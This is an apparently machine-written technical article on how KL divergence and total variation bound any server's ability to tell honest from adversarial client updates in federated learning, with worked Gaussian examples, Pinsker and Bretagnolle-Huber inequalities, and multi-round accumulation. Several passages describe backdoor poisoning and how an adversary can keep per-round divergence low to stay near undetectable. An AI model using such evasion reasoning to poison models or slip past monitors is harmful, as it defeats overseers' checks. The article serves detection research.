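# Kullback-Leibler divergence as a limit on telling honest from adversarial updates in federated learning

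## Client updates as a statistical decision problem

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices or inside separate organisations. A central server holds the model, and the participants, called clients, train copies of it on their own data and send back only the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, with mobile phones in mind. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list uses including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and the credit rating of small firms at WeBank.

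The server cannot check how a client computed its update because the data never leave the client. Some clients may be adversarial, and the server can only use statistical tests on what clients send to identify them. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, limits how well any such test can do.

### One round of federated averaging

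Federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t, the server sends its current vector of model parameters, w_t, to a random fraction of the clients. Client k splits its n_k training examples into mini-batches of size B and passes over them E times, taking one step of gradient descent per mini-batch, for about E·n_k/B steps in all. A client with 600 examples, mini-batches of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps. Each client then returns its new parameters, and the server averages them, weighting each client in proportion to n_k.

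The server knows w_t, so it loses nothing if the client sends only the difference between its new parameters and w_t. Write x_k for this difference, the *client update*, and n for the number of examples that the round's clients hold between them. The server's step is then

w_{t+1} = w_t + Σ (n_k/n) · x_k.

These vectors are long. One of the small digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained had 199,210 parameters. *FedLNS* (2026), which proposes a screening method for federated language models, gives the size of a single update to such a model as millions or billions of parameters.

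Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by a plain average, or any other fixed weighted sum, a single adversarial client that knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector it chooses. In this literature, "Byzantine" means free to behave arbitrarily. They add that the server could undo the damage by setting that client's weight to zero, but would first have to identify the client.

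### Honest updates and the distribution P

A client can follow the protocol and still send an update that nobody could have predicted exactly. The server picks each round's clients at random, and each client holds one user's data, which McMahan and colleagues stress will not be representative of the population. The client then splits its data into mini-batches at random, so a second run on the same phone would end at slightly different parameters. Some networks also include random elements, such as dropout layers, which switch off units at random during training. Noise added for privacy is another source of randomness. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes local differential privacy, in which each client randomises its report before sending it.

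The server initialises the first model at random, but every client in a given round starts from the same model, w_t. Averaging depends on this shared start. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two networks trained from different random starts, the result performed badly, but when the two networks shared a start, their average performed better than either one. The starting point therefore shifts all the honest updates in a round together, and the server knows what it was. The *honest distribution* P is therefore defined as the distribution of the update from a client that follows the protocol on its own data, given the current model, so P changes from round to round.

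P combines sampling noise from mini-batches with differences between users. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, the direction in which the model's error changes fastest. Under that assumption, larger mini-batches help because the spread of honest updates falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size. Differences between users do not shrink in this way. If one person types in Portuguese and another in legal English, their updates will differ however large the batches are.

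### Adversarial updates and the distribution Q

The *adversarial distribution* Q describes the updates the server can expect from an adversarial client. Even if the adversary has a plan, its update also depends on its data, what it has learned about the other clients, and any random choices it makes to be less conspicuous. A predetermined update is the special case in which Q puts all its probability on one vector. The protocol and the users' data fix the honest distribution P, while the adversary chooses Q and may take P into account.

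Q describes a single update, so it does not capture dependence between updates. Such dependence can arise in the setting of Blanchard and colleagues, where adversarial clients can see the honest vectors and collude. Describing it takes a joint distribution over all the updates in a round.

Zhang and colleagues divide the adversary's aims into two. In an untargeted attack, the adversary tries to reduce the model's overall accuracy or stop training from converging. In a targeted attack, the adversary tries to produce particular errors, most often through a *backdoor*, where the model performs normally unless an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Their example is a self-driving car that reads a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit. The two aims favour different choices of Q, since a backdoor is most useful in a model that otherwise works well.

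Detection requires Q and P to differ. *FedRecover* (2022) calls it "essentially a binary classification problem" that exploits a statistical difference between the two kinds of client. *STAR-FL* (2026) reports that in backdoor attacks, honest updates were widely spread, while the malicious ones, which shared a goal, resembled one another. But if an adversary sends updates drawn from P, no test can tell it from an honest client.

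### The test and its two errors

Take one update x and two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that x came from P, the alternative that it came from Q. A test is a rule that picks out a set A of vectors and flags the client whenever x falls in A. It can go wrong in two ways:

- a *false alarm* flags an honest update, with probability α = P(A);
- a *missed detection* accepts an adversarial one, with probability β = 1 − Q(A).

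If honest and adversarial clients are equally likely beforehand, the test errs with probability (α + β)/2. A test that ignores the client's update has an error probability of one half. Flagging nobody gives α = 0 and β = 1, flagging everybody gives the reverse, and flagging by coin toss gives one half for each. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure for backdoor detection, where a fair coin decides whether a model's training data are clean or contain a backdoor and the detector has to tell which.

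Equal priors are a convention that gives a simple scale, but they describe most deployments poorly. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* that attacks on real systems are infrequent and that defences which discard suspicious updates reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. Suppose that 10 clients in 1,000 are adversarial and that a test has α = 0.05 and β = 0.1. Its error under equal priors is only 0.075, yet it flags about 50 honest clients and 9 adversarial ones, so about 85% of the flagged clients are honest. In general, if a fraction π of clients is adversarial, the error is (1 − π)α + πβ, and a server needs to know α and β separately to calculate it.

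Reducing one error tends to increase the other. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) notes that a large threshold on the distance between updates misses anomalies, while a small one flags honest clients whose data merely vary. A server can set α from P alone. Han and colleagues score each client's model by its distance from the previous global model, fit a normal distribution to the scores, and remove any client more than λ standard deviations above the mean. If the scores are normal, their bound on α at λ = 3 is about 0.0015. *GShield* (2025) similarly fits a Gaussian to similarity scores from an initial trusted phase and excludes later updates that deviate from it. Neither calculation uses Q, so neither determines β, which depends on how far the adversary chooses to deviate from honest updates.

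Detection is easiest when the server knows both P and Q exactly. Any limit on detection in that case also applies to a server with less information, so the definitions below assume that both distributions are known.

### Total variation and KL divergence

The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

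The total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same vectors. The sum α + β equals 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)), and Q(A) − P(A) is at most TV, so no choice of A can bring the average error below (1 − TV)/2.

The *KL divergence* starts from a single observation. The logarithm of p(x)/q(x), the ratio of the two densities at x, measures how strongly x favours the honest hypothesis over the adversarial one. Averaging it over honest updates gives

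D(P‖Q) = average under P of ln(p(x)/q(x)),

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Exchanging the roles gives D(Q‖P), the average strength of the evidence against a client that really is adversarial. Both are zero when P = Q and positive otherwise. In general they differ from each other, and neither has an upper limit. The divergence can even be infinite: as *Federated and differentially private estimation of KL divergence* (2024) notes, it is finite only if the second distribution gives positive probability wherever the first does.

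A two-outcome case shows all of this by hand. Let the server record only whether an update is large or small, and suppose that honest updates are large with probability 0.1 and adversarial ones with probability 0.5. Then

- TV = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4;
- D(P‖Q) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368 nats;
- D(Q‖P) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats.

The best test flags large updates. It has α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, so its average error is 0.3, which equals (1 − 0.4)/2.

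Now suppose that honest updates are never large. D(Q‖P) becomes infinite, because a single large update proves that the sender is adversarial. D(P‖Q) is only ln 2 (0.693), because a small update could come from either kind of sender. The best test still misses the small adversarial updates, which are half of the adversarial total, so its average error is 0.25. Detection can therefore be quite poor even when the divergence in one direction is infinite, and any statement about "the" KL divergence has to specify its direction.

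### One coordinate with Gaussian noise

The simplest example with continuous values looks at one coordinate of the update. Honest values follow N(0, σ²), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Adversarial values follow N(δ, σ²): the same spread, shifted by a positive amount δ. The log ratio of the densities at x is

ln(p(x)/q(x)) = [(x − δ)² − x²]/(2σ²) = (δ² − 2δx)/(2σ²).

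Under P, x averages zero, so the second term vanishes and D(P‖Q) = δ²/(2σ²). Under Q, x averages δ, and the same calculation gives the same value for D(Q‖P). The two divergences generally differ, but they are equal in this example because P and Q have the same spread.

The test with the smallest average error flags x when it exceeds δ/2, the midpoint where the two densities cross. By symmetry, α and β are then equal.

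| Shift δ | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation | Smallest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.480 |
| 1σ | 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.309 |
| 2σ | 2 | 0.683 | 0.159 |
| 3σ | 4.5 | 0.866 | 0.067 |

The divergence depends only on the ratio δ/σ, so an adversarial shift of a given size is harder to detect when honest updates vary more. *FedLNS* describes how this variation can obscure malicious deviations. If mini-batch sampling were the only source of variation, quadrupling the batch size would halve σ and quadruple the divergence. It would have little effect where σ comes mostly from differences between users.

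The example covers only a change of mean. Adversarial updates may instead differ from honest ones in spread, as when they are more alike, which is the the kind of attack *STAR-FL* describes. If Q has mean 0 and half the standard deviation of P, then D(P‖Q) is 0.807 and D(Q‖P) is 0.318, although a comparison of means would find no difference.

### This client, any client, or the model

The question so far has been whether one particular client is adversarial. Discussions of federated learning often conflate this with whether any client in the round is adversarial and whether the averaged model is harmed, but the three questions can have different answers.

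Han and colleagues separate detecting an attack from identifying the attackers. Each round, their system first compares the clients' models with reference models from earlier rounds to decide whether an attack may be under way, and only then examines individual clients for removal. A test that rarely flags any one honest client can still produce frequent false alarms over a whole round. If the false-alarm rate per client is α = 0.01 and all 100 clients are honest and independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

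Conversely, the server can be fairly confident of an attack and still have little idea which clients to exclude. In the Gaussian example, suppose the server knows that either none or 30 of its 100 clients are adversarial, each with a shift of σ. The sum of the 100 values has a standard deviation of 10σ, and an attack raises its mean from 0 to 30σ, or by three standard deviations. The server can detect this shift with an average error of 0.067, but the error for any individual client, judged by its own value, remains 0.309.

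A server can address harm to the averaged model without identifying which clients are adversarial. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* distinguishes two checks on an update: whether it would worsen the model's performance on held-out data, and whether it differs statistically from the other updates. An honest client with unusual data may fail the second check without doing any damage, and an adversarial update may enter the model and have little effect. Blanchard and colleagues designed a rule called Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its nearest neighbours. Their proof allows for Krum picking an adversarial update, but shows that under their conditions such an update must still lie near the true gradient.

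*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure for this third question. A rule's robustness coefficient is the squared distance between the server's result and the average of the honest updates, divided by the variance of the honest updates, in the worst case over all possible inputs and all choices of which clients are honest. The paper proves that with f adversarial clients out of n, no rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). For 10 adversaries among 100 clients, this lower bound is 0.125, which means a worst-case error of at least about a third of the honest updates' standard deviation. The bound applies even to rules that don't try to flag clients.

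## The error bound for a single decision

When a server knows P and Q and sees one update, the likelihood-ratio test attains the minimum average error of (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between P and Q. For vectors with millions of entries, though, total variation is an integral that seldom has a closed form. The KL divergence is often easier to calculate, and Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality use it to give a lower bound on every detector's average error.

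### The test with the smallest error

Suppose the server may flag an update at random, and write s(x) for the probability that it flags x. A rule that always flags the vectors in a set A and never flags the others has s(x) = 1 inside A and 0 outside. The false-alarm probability α is the average of s under P, and 1 − β is its average under Q, so

α + β = 1 − ∫ s(x) [q(x) − p(x)] dx.

The server wants the integral to be as large as possible. It should therefore set s(x) = 1 wherever q(x) > p(x) and s(x) = 0 wherever q(x) < p(x). Where the densities are equal, the choice makes no difference. This is the likelihood-ratio test with multiple 1, and its integral is the whole area by which q rises above p. No event can have a larger difference between its two probabilities, so that area is the total variation distance, and

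smallest possible α + β = 1 − TV(P, Q).

Randomising gains nothing here, since the best s takes only the values 0 and 1.

The same quantity is also the overlap of the two densities, ∫ min(p(x), q(x)) dx, an identity that *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) derives in its appendix. At each x, flagging the update adds p(x) to the sum of the errors and accepting it adds q(x), so the best test chooses whichever adds less.

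A server that fears false alarms more than missed detections can raise the multiple. Let A_c be the set of vectors where q(x) > c·p(x), and compare the test that flags A_c with any other test s. Where q(x) − c·p(x) is positive, the first test flags with probability 1, which s cannot exceed, and where it is negative the first test never flags. Hence

[1_{A_c}(x) − s(x)] · [q(x) − c·p(x)] ≥ 0 at every x,

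where 1_{A_c}(x) is 1 inside A_c and 0 outside. Integrating gives

(detections by A_c − detections by s) ≥ c · (false alarms by A_c − false alarms by s),

with both counted as probabilities. If s has no more false alarms than A_c, the right-hand side is at least zero, so s cannot catch more adversarial updates. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and it makes the likelihood-ratio test the best one at every false-alarm rate that it can attain.

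The lemma also covers unequal priors. If a fraction π of clients is adversarial, the error (1 − π)α + πβ is smallest at c = (1 − π)/π. With 10 adversaries among 1,000 clients, c is 99. In the one-coordinate Gaussian example with a shift of 2σ, where equal priors give an error of 0.159, the best test for 1% adversaries flags values above about 3.3σ. This test has α = 0.0005 and β = 0.90, so it catches on average one of the ten adversaries. Its overall error is 0.0095, compared with 0.01 for a server that never flags anyone.

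### Processing an update cannot help

Detectors usually put a threshold on a quantity such as a norm, a distance from the previous model, a cosine similarity or the output of a neural network, rather than working with the densities of whole updates. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the two distributions of anything the server computes from x is at most D(P‖Q).

The proof takes a few lines when the computation has finitely many possible results. Take one result t, and consider only the honest updates that lead to it. The logarithm is concave, so the average of ln(q/p) over these updates is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. That average ratio is at most Q(t)/P(t), where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities of the result t. Reversing the sign, multiplying by P(t) and adding over all results gives

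D(P‖Q) ≥ Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)),

and the right-hand side is the divergence between the two distributions of results. Equality holds if the ratio q/p is constant among the updates that share a result. A computation that the server can invert therefore loses nothing, and neither does one that keeps only the likelihood ratio.

Discarding the wrong feature of an update can remove nearly all the information that distinguishes adversarial updates from honest ones. If the adversary shifts one Gaussian coordinate by 0.2σ, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the smallest possible average error is 0.460. If the detector records only the coordinate's absolute value, the divergence falls to about 0.0004 and the smallest possible error rises to 0.495.

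The most drastic processing reduces the update to the verdict itself, "flag" or "accept". Honest updates lead to a flag with probability α and adversarial ones with probability 1 − β, so

D(P‖Q) ≥ α ln(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β).

The right-hand side is the divergence between two biased coins. This *two-outcome inequality* restricts α and β jointly, and the simpler bounds below all follow from it. It also holds for randomised detectors, as Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, show with a short argument. They attach to each observation an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and let the detector flag if that number is at most s(x). The extra number has the same distribution under both hypotheses, so it leaves the divergence unchanged. (Fano's inequality, in their title, concerns choices among several hypotheses.)

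A server may also consult data other than x, such as a validation set or the updates of other clients. If those data are independent of x and have the same distribution whether or not this client is adversarial, they serve only as another source of random numbers. Updates from colluding clients and earlier updates from the same client violate that condition. The observation must then include those data along with x, and the same inequality applies to their joint distribution.

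### The same measure in steganography

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) described its detection as a hypothesis test of this kind, in which an observer sees a message and has to decide whether it is an innocent cover or carries hidden information. Cachin measured the security of a hiding scheme by the KL divergence (also called relative entropy) between the distributions of the two kinds of message, and used it to derive limits on how well any observer can tell them apart.

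The sender who hides a message corresponds to the adversarial client, and the observer corresponds to the server, although Cachin calls the observer the adversary. Besides passing inspection, the sender's message must carry information, just as the client's update must change the model. Cachin showed that secure schemes exist if the cover messages meet certain conditions, and presented a universal scheme that does not require knowing their distribution.

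The two-outcome inequality is especially simple for a detector that must never accuse an innocent party. With α = 0 its first term vanishes and the second is ln(1/β), so

β ≥ exp(−D(P‖Q)).

At a divergence of 0.02 nats, such a detector misses at least 98% of adversarial updates, and at 2 nats it misses at least 13.5%. In the coin example where honest updates are never large but half the adversarial ones are, D(P‖Q) is ln 2 and the detector misses half the adversarial updates, which is exactly the minimum the bound allows.

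### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality replaces the logarithms with a square:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2).

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a proof, taken from lecture notes by Yihong Wu, that begins with two coins. Let the first land heads with probability a and the second with probability b. The divergence between them is

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) = ∫ from b to a of (a − x)/(x(1 − x)) dx.

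To check the equality, differentiate a ln x + (1 − a) ln(1 − x), which gives the integrand. The product x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, so the integral is at least

4 ∫ from b to a of (a − x) dx = 2(a − b)².

For coins, a − b is the total variation distance up to sign, so this proves the inequality in the two-outcome case. For general P and Q, recording only whether an event A happened gives two coins with biases P(A) and Q(A), so the data-processing inequality implies D(P‖Q) ≥ 2(P(A) − Q(A))². This holds for every A, and for the event with the largest difference it is Pinsker's inequality.

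For a detector it means that

α + β ≥ 1 − √(D(P‖Q)/2),

and that the equal-prior error is at least ½ − ½√(D(P‖Q)/2). To keep every detector within ε of a coin toss, an adversary needs only a divergence of 8ε² or less. For an error of at least 0.45, ε is 0.05 and the allowance is 0.02 nats.

Pinsker's inequality treats all events alike, which wastes information about a server that insists on few false alarms. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a new proof of a refinement by Ordentlich and Weinberger that uses the false-alarm rate. Applied with the adversarial distribution first, it bounds the share of adversarial updates that a test can catch:

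1 − β ≤ α + √(D(Q‖P)/φ(α)), where φ(α) = ln((1 − α)/α)/(1 − 2α).

The factor φ(α) equals 2 at α = ½, which gives Pinsker's inequality, and it grows without limit as α approaches zero. At α = 0.01 it is 4.69. With a divergence of 0.02, a test at this α can catch at most 11% of adversarial updates by Pinsker's inequality and at most 7.5% by the refinement. Solving the two-outcome inequality numerically, with P and Q exchanged, gives a limit of 3.6%. If the updates are Gaussian with a shift of 0.2σ, the best test catches 1.7%.

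### The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality

Total variation never exceeds 1, but Pinsker's bound on it reaches 1 at a divergence of 2 and keeps growing. At divergences of 2 or more, the bound therefore cannot rule out perfect detection. Canonne points out that it cannot show that two distributions with a divergence of 2.01 overlap, although any two distributions with a finite divergence must.

Bretagnolle and Huber closed this gap in 1978 with

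TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − exp(−D(P‖Q))).

One of the proofs in Canonne's note, which extends an argument from a textbook by Tsybakov, starts from the overlap. The smaller density integrates to 1 − TV. The two densities together integrate to 2, so the larger one integrates to 1 + TV. Multiply these and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

1 − TV² = (∫ min(p, q) dx)(∫ max(p, q) dx) ≥ (∫ √(pq) dx)².

The last integral is the average under P of √(q/p). Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of this average is at least the average of ½ ln(q/p), which is −½D(P‖Q). Squaring the integral removes the half, so

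1 − TV² ≥ exp(−D(P‖Q)),

and rearranging gives the inequality. A form in terms of the two errors follows because 1 − TV² is (1 − TV)(1 + TV), which is at most 2(1 − TV):

α + β ≥ ½ exp(−D(P‖Q)).

This version is weaker but easier to work with, and it stays positive whenever the divergence is finite. Gerchinovitz and colleagues improve its factor from ½ to exp(−1/e), or about 0.69. Their version is better than the square-root form at some divergences and worse at others.

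*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) applies the exponential form to a federated server whose clients learn by trial and reward. The server has to estimate how much reward an action will bring, so the two hypotheses are two environments with different rewards, not two accounts of which client is adversarial. The adversaries fabricate reports so that everything the server receives has the same distribution in both environments. The divergence is then zero, and the inequality implies that the two error probabilities sum to at least ½. The paper concludes that in one of the environments the server's estimate misses by a stated margin with probability at least ¼. This bound is valid, but identical distributions force the two error probabilities to sum to exactly 1, and using that fact directly would raise the bound to ½.

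Pinsker's bound is tighter than the square-root bound up to a divergence of about 1.6 nats. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses this threshold to choose between them. Canonne proves that the square-root bound on total variation is never more than √2 times Pinsker's, so someone who wants a single formula can use it at all divergences with little loss. A server designer can also calculate both and keep the one that guarantees the larger error.

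### Choosing the direction of the divergence

Neither proof uses the fact that P is the honest distribution. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the total variation but turns D(P‖Q) into D(Q‖P), so each inequality holds with either divergence. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023), for example, states Pinsker's inequality with the order reversed. The smaller of the two divergences gives the stronger guarantee.

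In the previous section's example of large and small updates, Pinsker's inequality shows that the average error is at least 0.286 using D(P‖Q) = 0.368, or at least 0.247 using D(Q‖P) = 0.511. The exact minimum is 0.3. If honest updates are never large, D(Q‖P) is infinite and gives no useful bound, but D(P‖Q) = 0.693 still gives a bound of 0.206, compared with an exact minimum of 0.25.

The order of P and Q matters in bounds that treat α and β differently. A test with no false alarms has β ≥ exp(−D(P‖Q)), while a test that never misses an adversary has α ≥ exp(−D(Q‖P)). A server that tolerates no false alarms cannot use D(Q‖P) in the first bound, even if it is smaller than D(P‖Q).

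### The Gaussian example in numbers

For a shift of δ in one Gaussian coordinate, the KL divergence is δ²/(2σ²) in both directions. The exact error with equal priors is Φ(−δ/(2σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table also gives the largest lower bound on this error that the KL divergence alone can guarantee, using a formula explained below.

| Shift δ | KL (nats) | Pinsker's minimum | Bretagnolle-Huber minimum | Best minimum from one KL | Exact error |
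|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 0.02 | 0.450 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| 1σ | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.186 | 0.257 | 0.309 |
| 2σ | 2 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.067 | 0.159 |
| 3σ | 4.5 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.067 |

At 0.2σ the bound is close to the exact error. A designer who knows only that the divergence is 0.02 can rule out any detector with an error below 0.45, and knowing the full distributions would raise that figure by just 0.01. At 2σ Pinsker's inequality gives only the trivial bound of zero. The Bretagnolle-Huber minimum of 0.035 is less than a quarter of the exact error, so it is a poor estimate of how well the best detector can do.

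The Gaussian case also has an exact formula for the trade-off between the two errors. Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026), in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, write the smallest missed-detection probability at a given α as

β = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − δ/σ).

At α = 0.01, a shift of 0.2σ gives β = 0.983, and even a shift of 2σ gives β = 0.628. Aksoy and colleagues also trained a small neural network to separate two Gaussian classes whose means lay one standard deviation apart, which gives a divergence of 0.5. During training, the network's two error rates moved close to this curve and settled near the point where α and β both equal 0.309. A learned detector can therefore come close to the theoretical limit, at least in this simple case. But the network had labelled examples of both classes, and a server does not normally have labelled updates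 from the adversary it will face.

### When the bounds are tight

Pinsker's inequality holds with equality, to leading order, for a fair coin and a slightly biased one. Suppose the server records only the sign of one coordinate, which is positive with probability ½ for honest clients and ½ + ε for adversarial ones. The total variation is ε. The divergence D(P‖Q) is ½ ln(1/(1 − 4ε²)), which is approximately 2ε² for small ε, so Pinsker's bound on the total variation is approximately ε. At ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.0501 and the true value is 0.05. Canonne uses this pair to show that the inequality's constant is optimal.

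For small Gaussian shifts, the total variation is about δ/(σ√(2π)), or 0.399 δ/σ, while Pinsker's bound is 0.5 δ/σ. The bound is too large by a factor of √(π/2), about 1.25, however small the shift becomes. Almost all of this gap comes from the step in the proof that reduces each update to a verdict, because an update far above the threshold is stronger evidence than one just above it, but both produce the same flag. For small shifts, the verdict retains a fraction 2/π of the divergence, about 64%, and since the bound scales with the square root of the divergence, this loss gives the factor of √(π/2). The step for coins loses almost nothing, because the best test flags close to half of the updates of either kind, which makes x(1 − x) almost exactly 1/4.

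Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, worked out the best bound on total variation that one can obtain from the value of one KL divergence. Reducing any pair of distributions to the event where they differ most preserves their total variation and cannot raise their divergence, so it suffices to search over pairs of coins. For a divergence of K, the largest possible total variation is the minimum over η > 0 of

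1/(e^η − 1) + [ln((e^η − 1)/η) − 1 + K]/η.

This has no simpler form, but it is easy to minimise numerically, which is how the fifth column of the table was computed. At K = 2 the extreme pair of coins allows a detector with α of about 0.003 and β of about 0.13. A closed-form inequality due to Vajda, which Canonne quotes, comes nearer to this limit than Bretagnolle-Huber. It guarantees an error of at least 0.050 at K = 2, but it has to be solved numerically for the total variation.

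The exponential form of Bretagnolle-Huber is within a factor of two of the best possible bound at every divergence, as the following example shows. Let honest updates always be small, and let adversarial ones be small with probability exp(−K). Then D(P‖Q) is exactly K. The test that flags every large update has α = 0 and β = exp(−K), and no test has a lower total error, because the overlap of the two distributions is exp(−K). The inequality gives a lower bound of half that. The bound is therefore low at large divergences because some pairs really are that easy to tell apart. Gaussian updates at 2σ and 3σ are much harder to separate than these extreme pairs, but proving it requires more information about their shape than the KL divergence provides.

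### A large divergence does not guarantee detection

The inequalities so far bound total variation from above, and the KL divergence alone cannot give a positive lower bound. Let honest values of one coordinate be uniform on [0, 1] and adversarial values uniform on [0.01, 1.01]. Honest values fall below 0.01 with probability 0.01, where the adversarial density is zero, so D(P‖Q) is infinite. Adversarial values exceed 1 with the same probability, where the honest density is zero, so D(Q‖P) is also infinite. Yet the total variation is 0.01. The best test flags values above 1. It never raises a false alarm but misses 99% of adversarial updates, so its average error is 0.495.

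A single adversarial value above 1 is conclusive, which makes it infinitely strong evidence. The KL divergence is the average strength of the evidence, so it is infinite even if such a value appears only once in a hundred updates. The probability of error depends only on how often the evidence changes the server's decision. That is rare for a single update, but a server that sees the same client for hundreds of rounds has a much better chance of telling whether the client is honest.

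The same problem can occur when the divergences are finite. Suppose that each distribution gives the strip it previously left empty a density of exp(−1000). Both divergences are then about 10 nats, and the best average error is still about 0.495. At 10 nats, the exponential form of Bretagnolle-Huber guarantees only that the average error is at least about 0.00001. A divergence of 10 nats therefore doesn't prove that a good detector exists, since the best detector here is barely better than guessing.

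Sometimes the KL divergence is misleading in only one direction. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) compares a narrow Gaussian with a mixture that draws from the same Gaussian most of the time and from a much wider one with a small probability p. The total variation distance between them is at most p, but the divergence from the mixture to the narrow Gaussian is at least 1/(2√p) − 1.22, which is more than 48 nats for p = 0.0001. In the opposite direction the divergence is at most −ln(1 − p), or about 0.0001, because the mixture's density is everywhere at least 1 − p times the narrow one. Honest updates could follow such a mixture if a few users had very unusual data and the adversary imitated only the typical users. The smaller divergence would then correctly indicate that detection is close to guessing, while the larger one would wrongly suggest that detection is easy.

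To obtain a guarantee that detection will succeed, one has to limit how conclusive a single update can be. Adding the two divergences gives

D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P) = ∫ (p(x) − q(x)) ln(p(x)/q(x)) dx.

If the log ratio always lies between −M and M, the right-hand side is at most 2M times the total variation, so

TV(P, Q) ≥ [D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P)]/(2M).

In the modified uniform example, M is 1,000 and the divergences add up to about 20, which gives a lower bound of 0.01 on the total variation, equal to the true value. *Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability distributions of different dimensions* (2022) uses the same kind of assumption to bound the divergence from above. It fixes the smallest and largest values of the density ratio as well as the total variation.

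With finitely many outcomes, a minimum probability also gives a lower bound on total variation. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the bound D(P‖Q) ≤ (2/η)·TV² if every outcome has probability at least η under Q. A server could meet this condition by sorting updates into bins, but η cannot exceed one divided by the number of bins. With 1,000 bins and a divergence of 0.1 nats, the bound guarantees at best that total variation is at least 0.007, so the average error could still be as high as 0.496. For Gaussian updates the log ratio is unbounded, so a designer who wants to show that detection works has to calculate the total variation directly or build a test and measure its two error rates.

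## Evidence that builds up over rounds, coordinates and clients

A server can usually judge a client by more than one number from one round. Updates have many coordinates, a client may return for hundreds of rounds, and several adversarial clients may act together. The bounds on α and β still hold if P and Q describe everything the server sees. The divergence between P and Q can be far larger than for a single value, or no larger at all, depending on how the pieces of evidence are related.

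### Adding the divergence over rounds

Suppose the server sees n independent updates from one client, and the update in round t has distribution P_t if the client is honest and Q_t if it is adversarial. Joint densities of independent observations are products, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

D(P_1 × … × P_n ‖ Q_1 × … × Q_n) = D(P_1‖Q_1) + … + D(P_n‖Q_n).

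*On Stein's lemma in hypotheses testing in general non-asymptotic case* (Burnashev, 2022) uses the formula in this general form, where the distributions may differ between observations. The sum therefore still holds if the honest distribution changes during training, as long as the server knows P_t in every round.

Rounds of federated learning are not independent, because each model depends on the updates that came before. Write h_t for the history, meaning everything the server has seen before round t. The joint density is the product of the density of each update given its history, and the same argument gives the *chain rule*:

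D(P‖Q) = Σ_t (average under P of D(P_t(·|h_t) ‖ Q_t(·|h_t))).

The average is over the histories that an honest client would produce. If an adversary keeps the divergence in each round below ε for every history, the total divergence after n rounds is at most nε.

To keep every detector's average error at 0.45 or more over 100 rounds, an adversary has to spread the earlier allowance of 0.02 nats across them, which leaves 0.0002 nats per round. In the Gaussian example, its shift in each round has to fall from 0.2σ to 0.02σ, although these small shifts can still add up in the model.

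### Stein's lemma and its direction

Stein's lemma describes how fast missed detections become rare when the server fixes its false-alarm rate and keeps collecting independent updates. For any fixed α between 0 and 1, the smallest possible β satisfies

−(1/n) ln β → D(P‖Q) as n grows.

If honest updates follow P and adversarial updates follow Q, the probability of missing an adversary after n updates falls roughly as exp(−n·D(P‖Q)). *Distributed Detection in Ad Hoc Networks Through Quantized Consensus* (Zhu and Chen, 2016) describes a test that achieves this rate. It accepts a client if the average of ln(p/q) over its n updates is within a small ε of D(P‖Q). By the law of large numbers, an honest client passes with probability approaching 1 as n grows. For any sequence of updates that passes, the adversarial density is at most exp(−n(D(P‖Q) − ε)) times the honest density, so the probability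 that an adversary passes is also at most exp(−n(D(P‖Q) − ε)).

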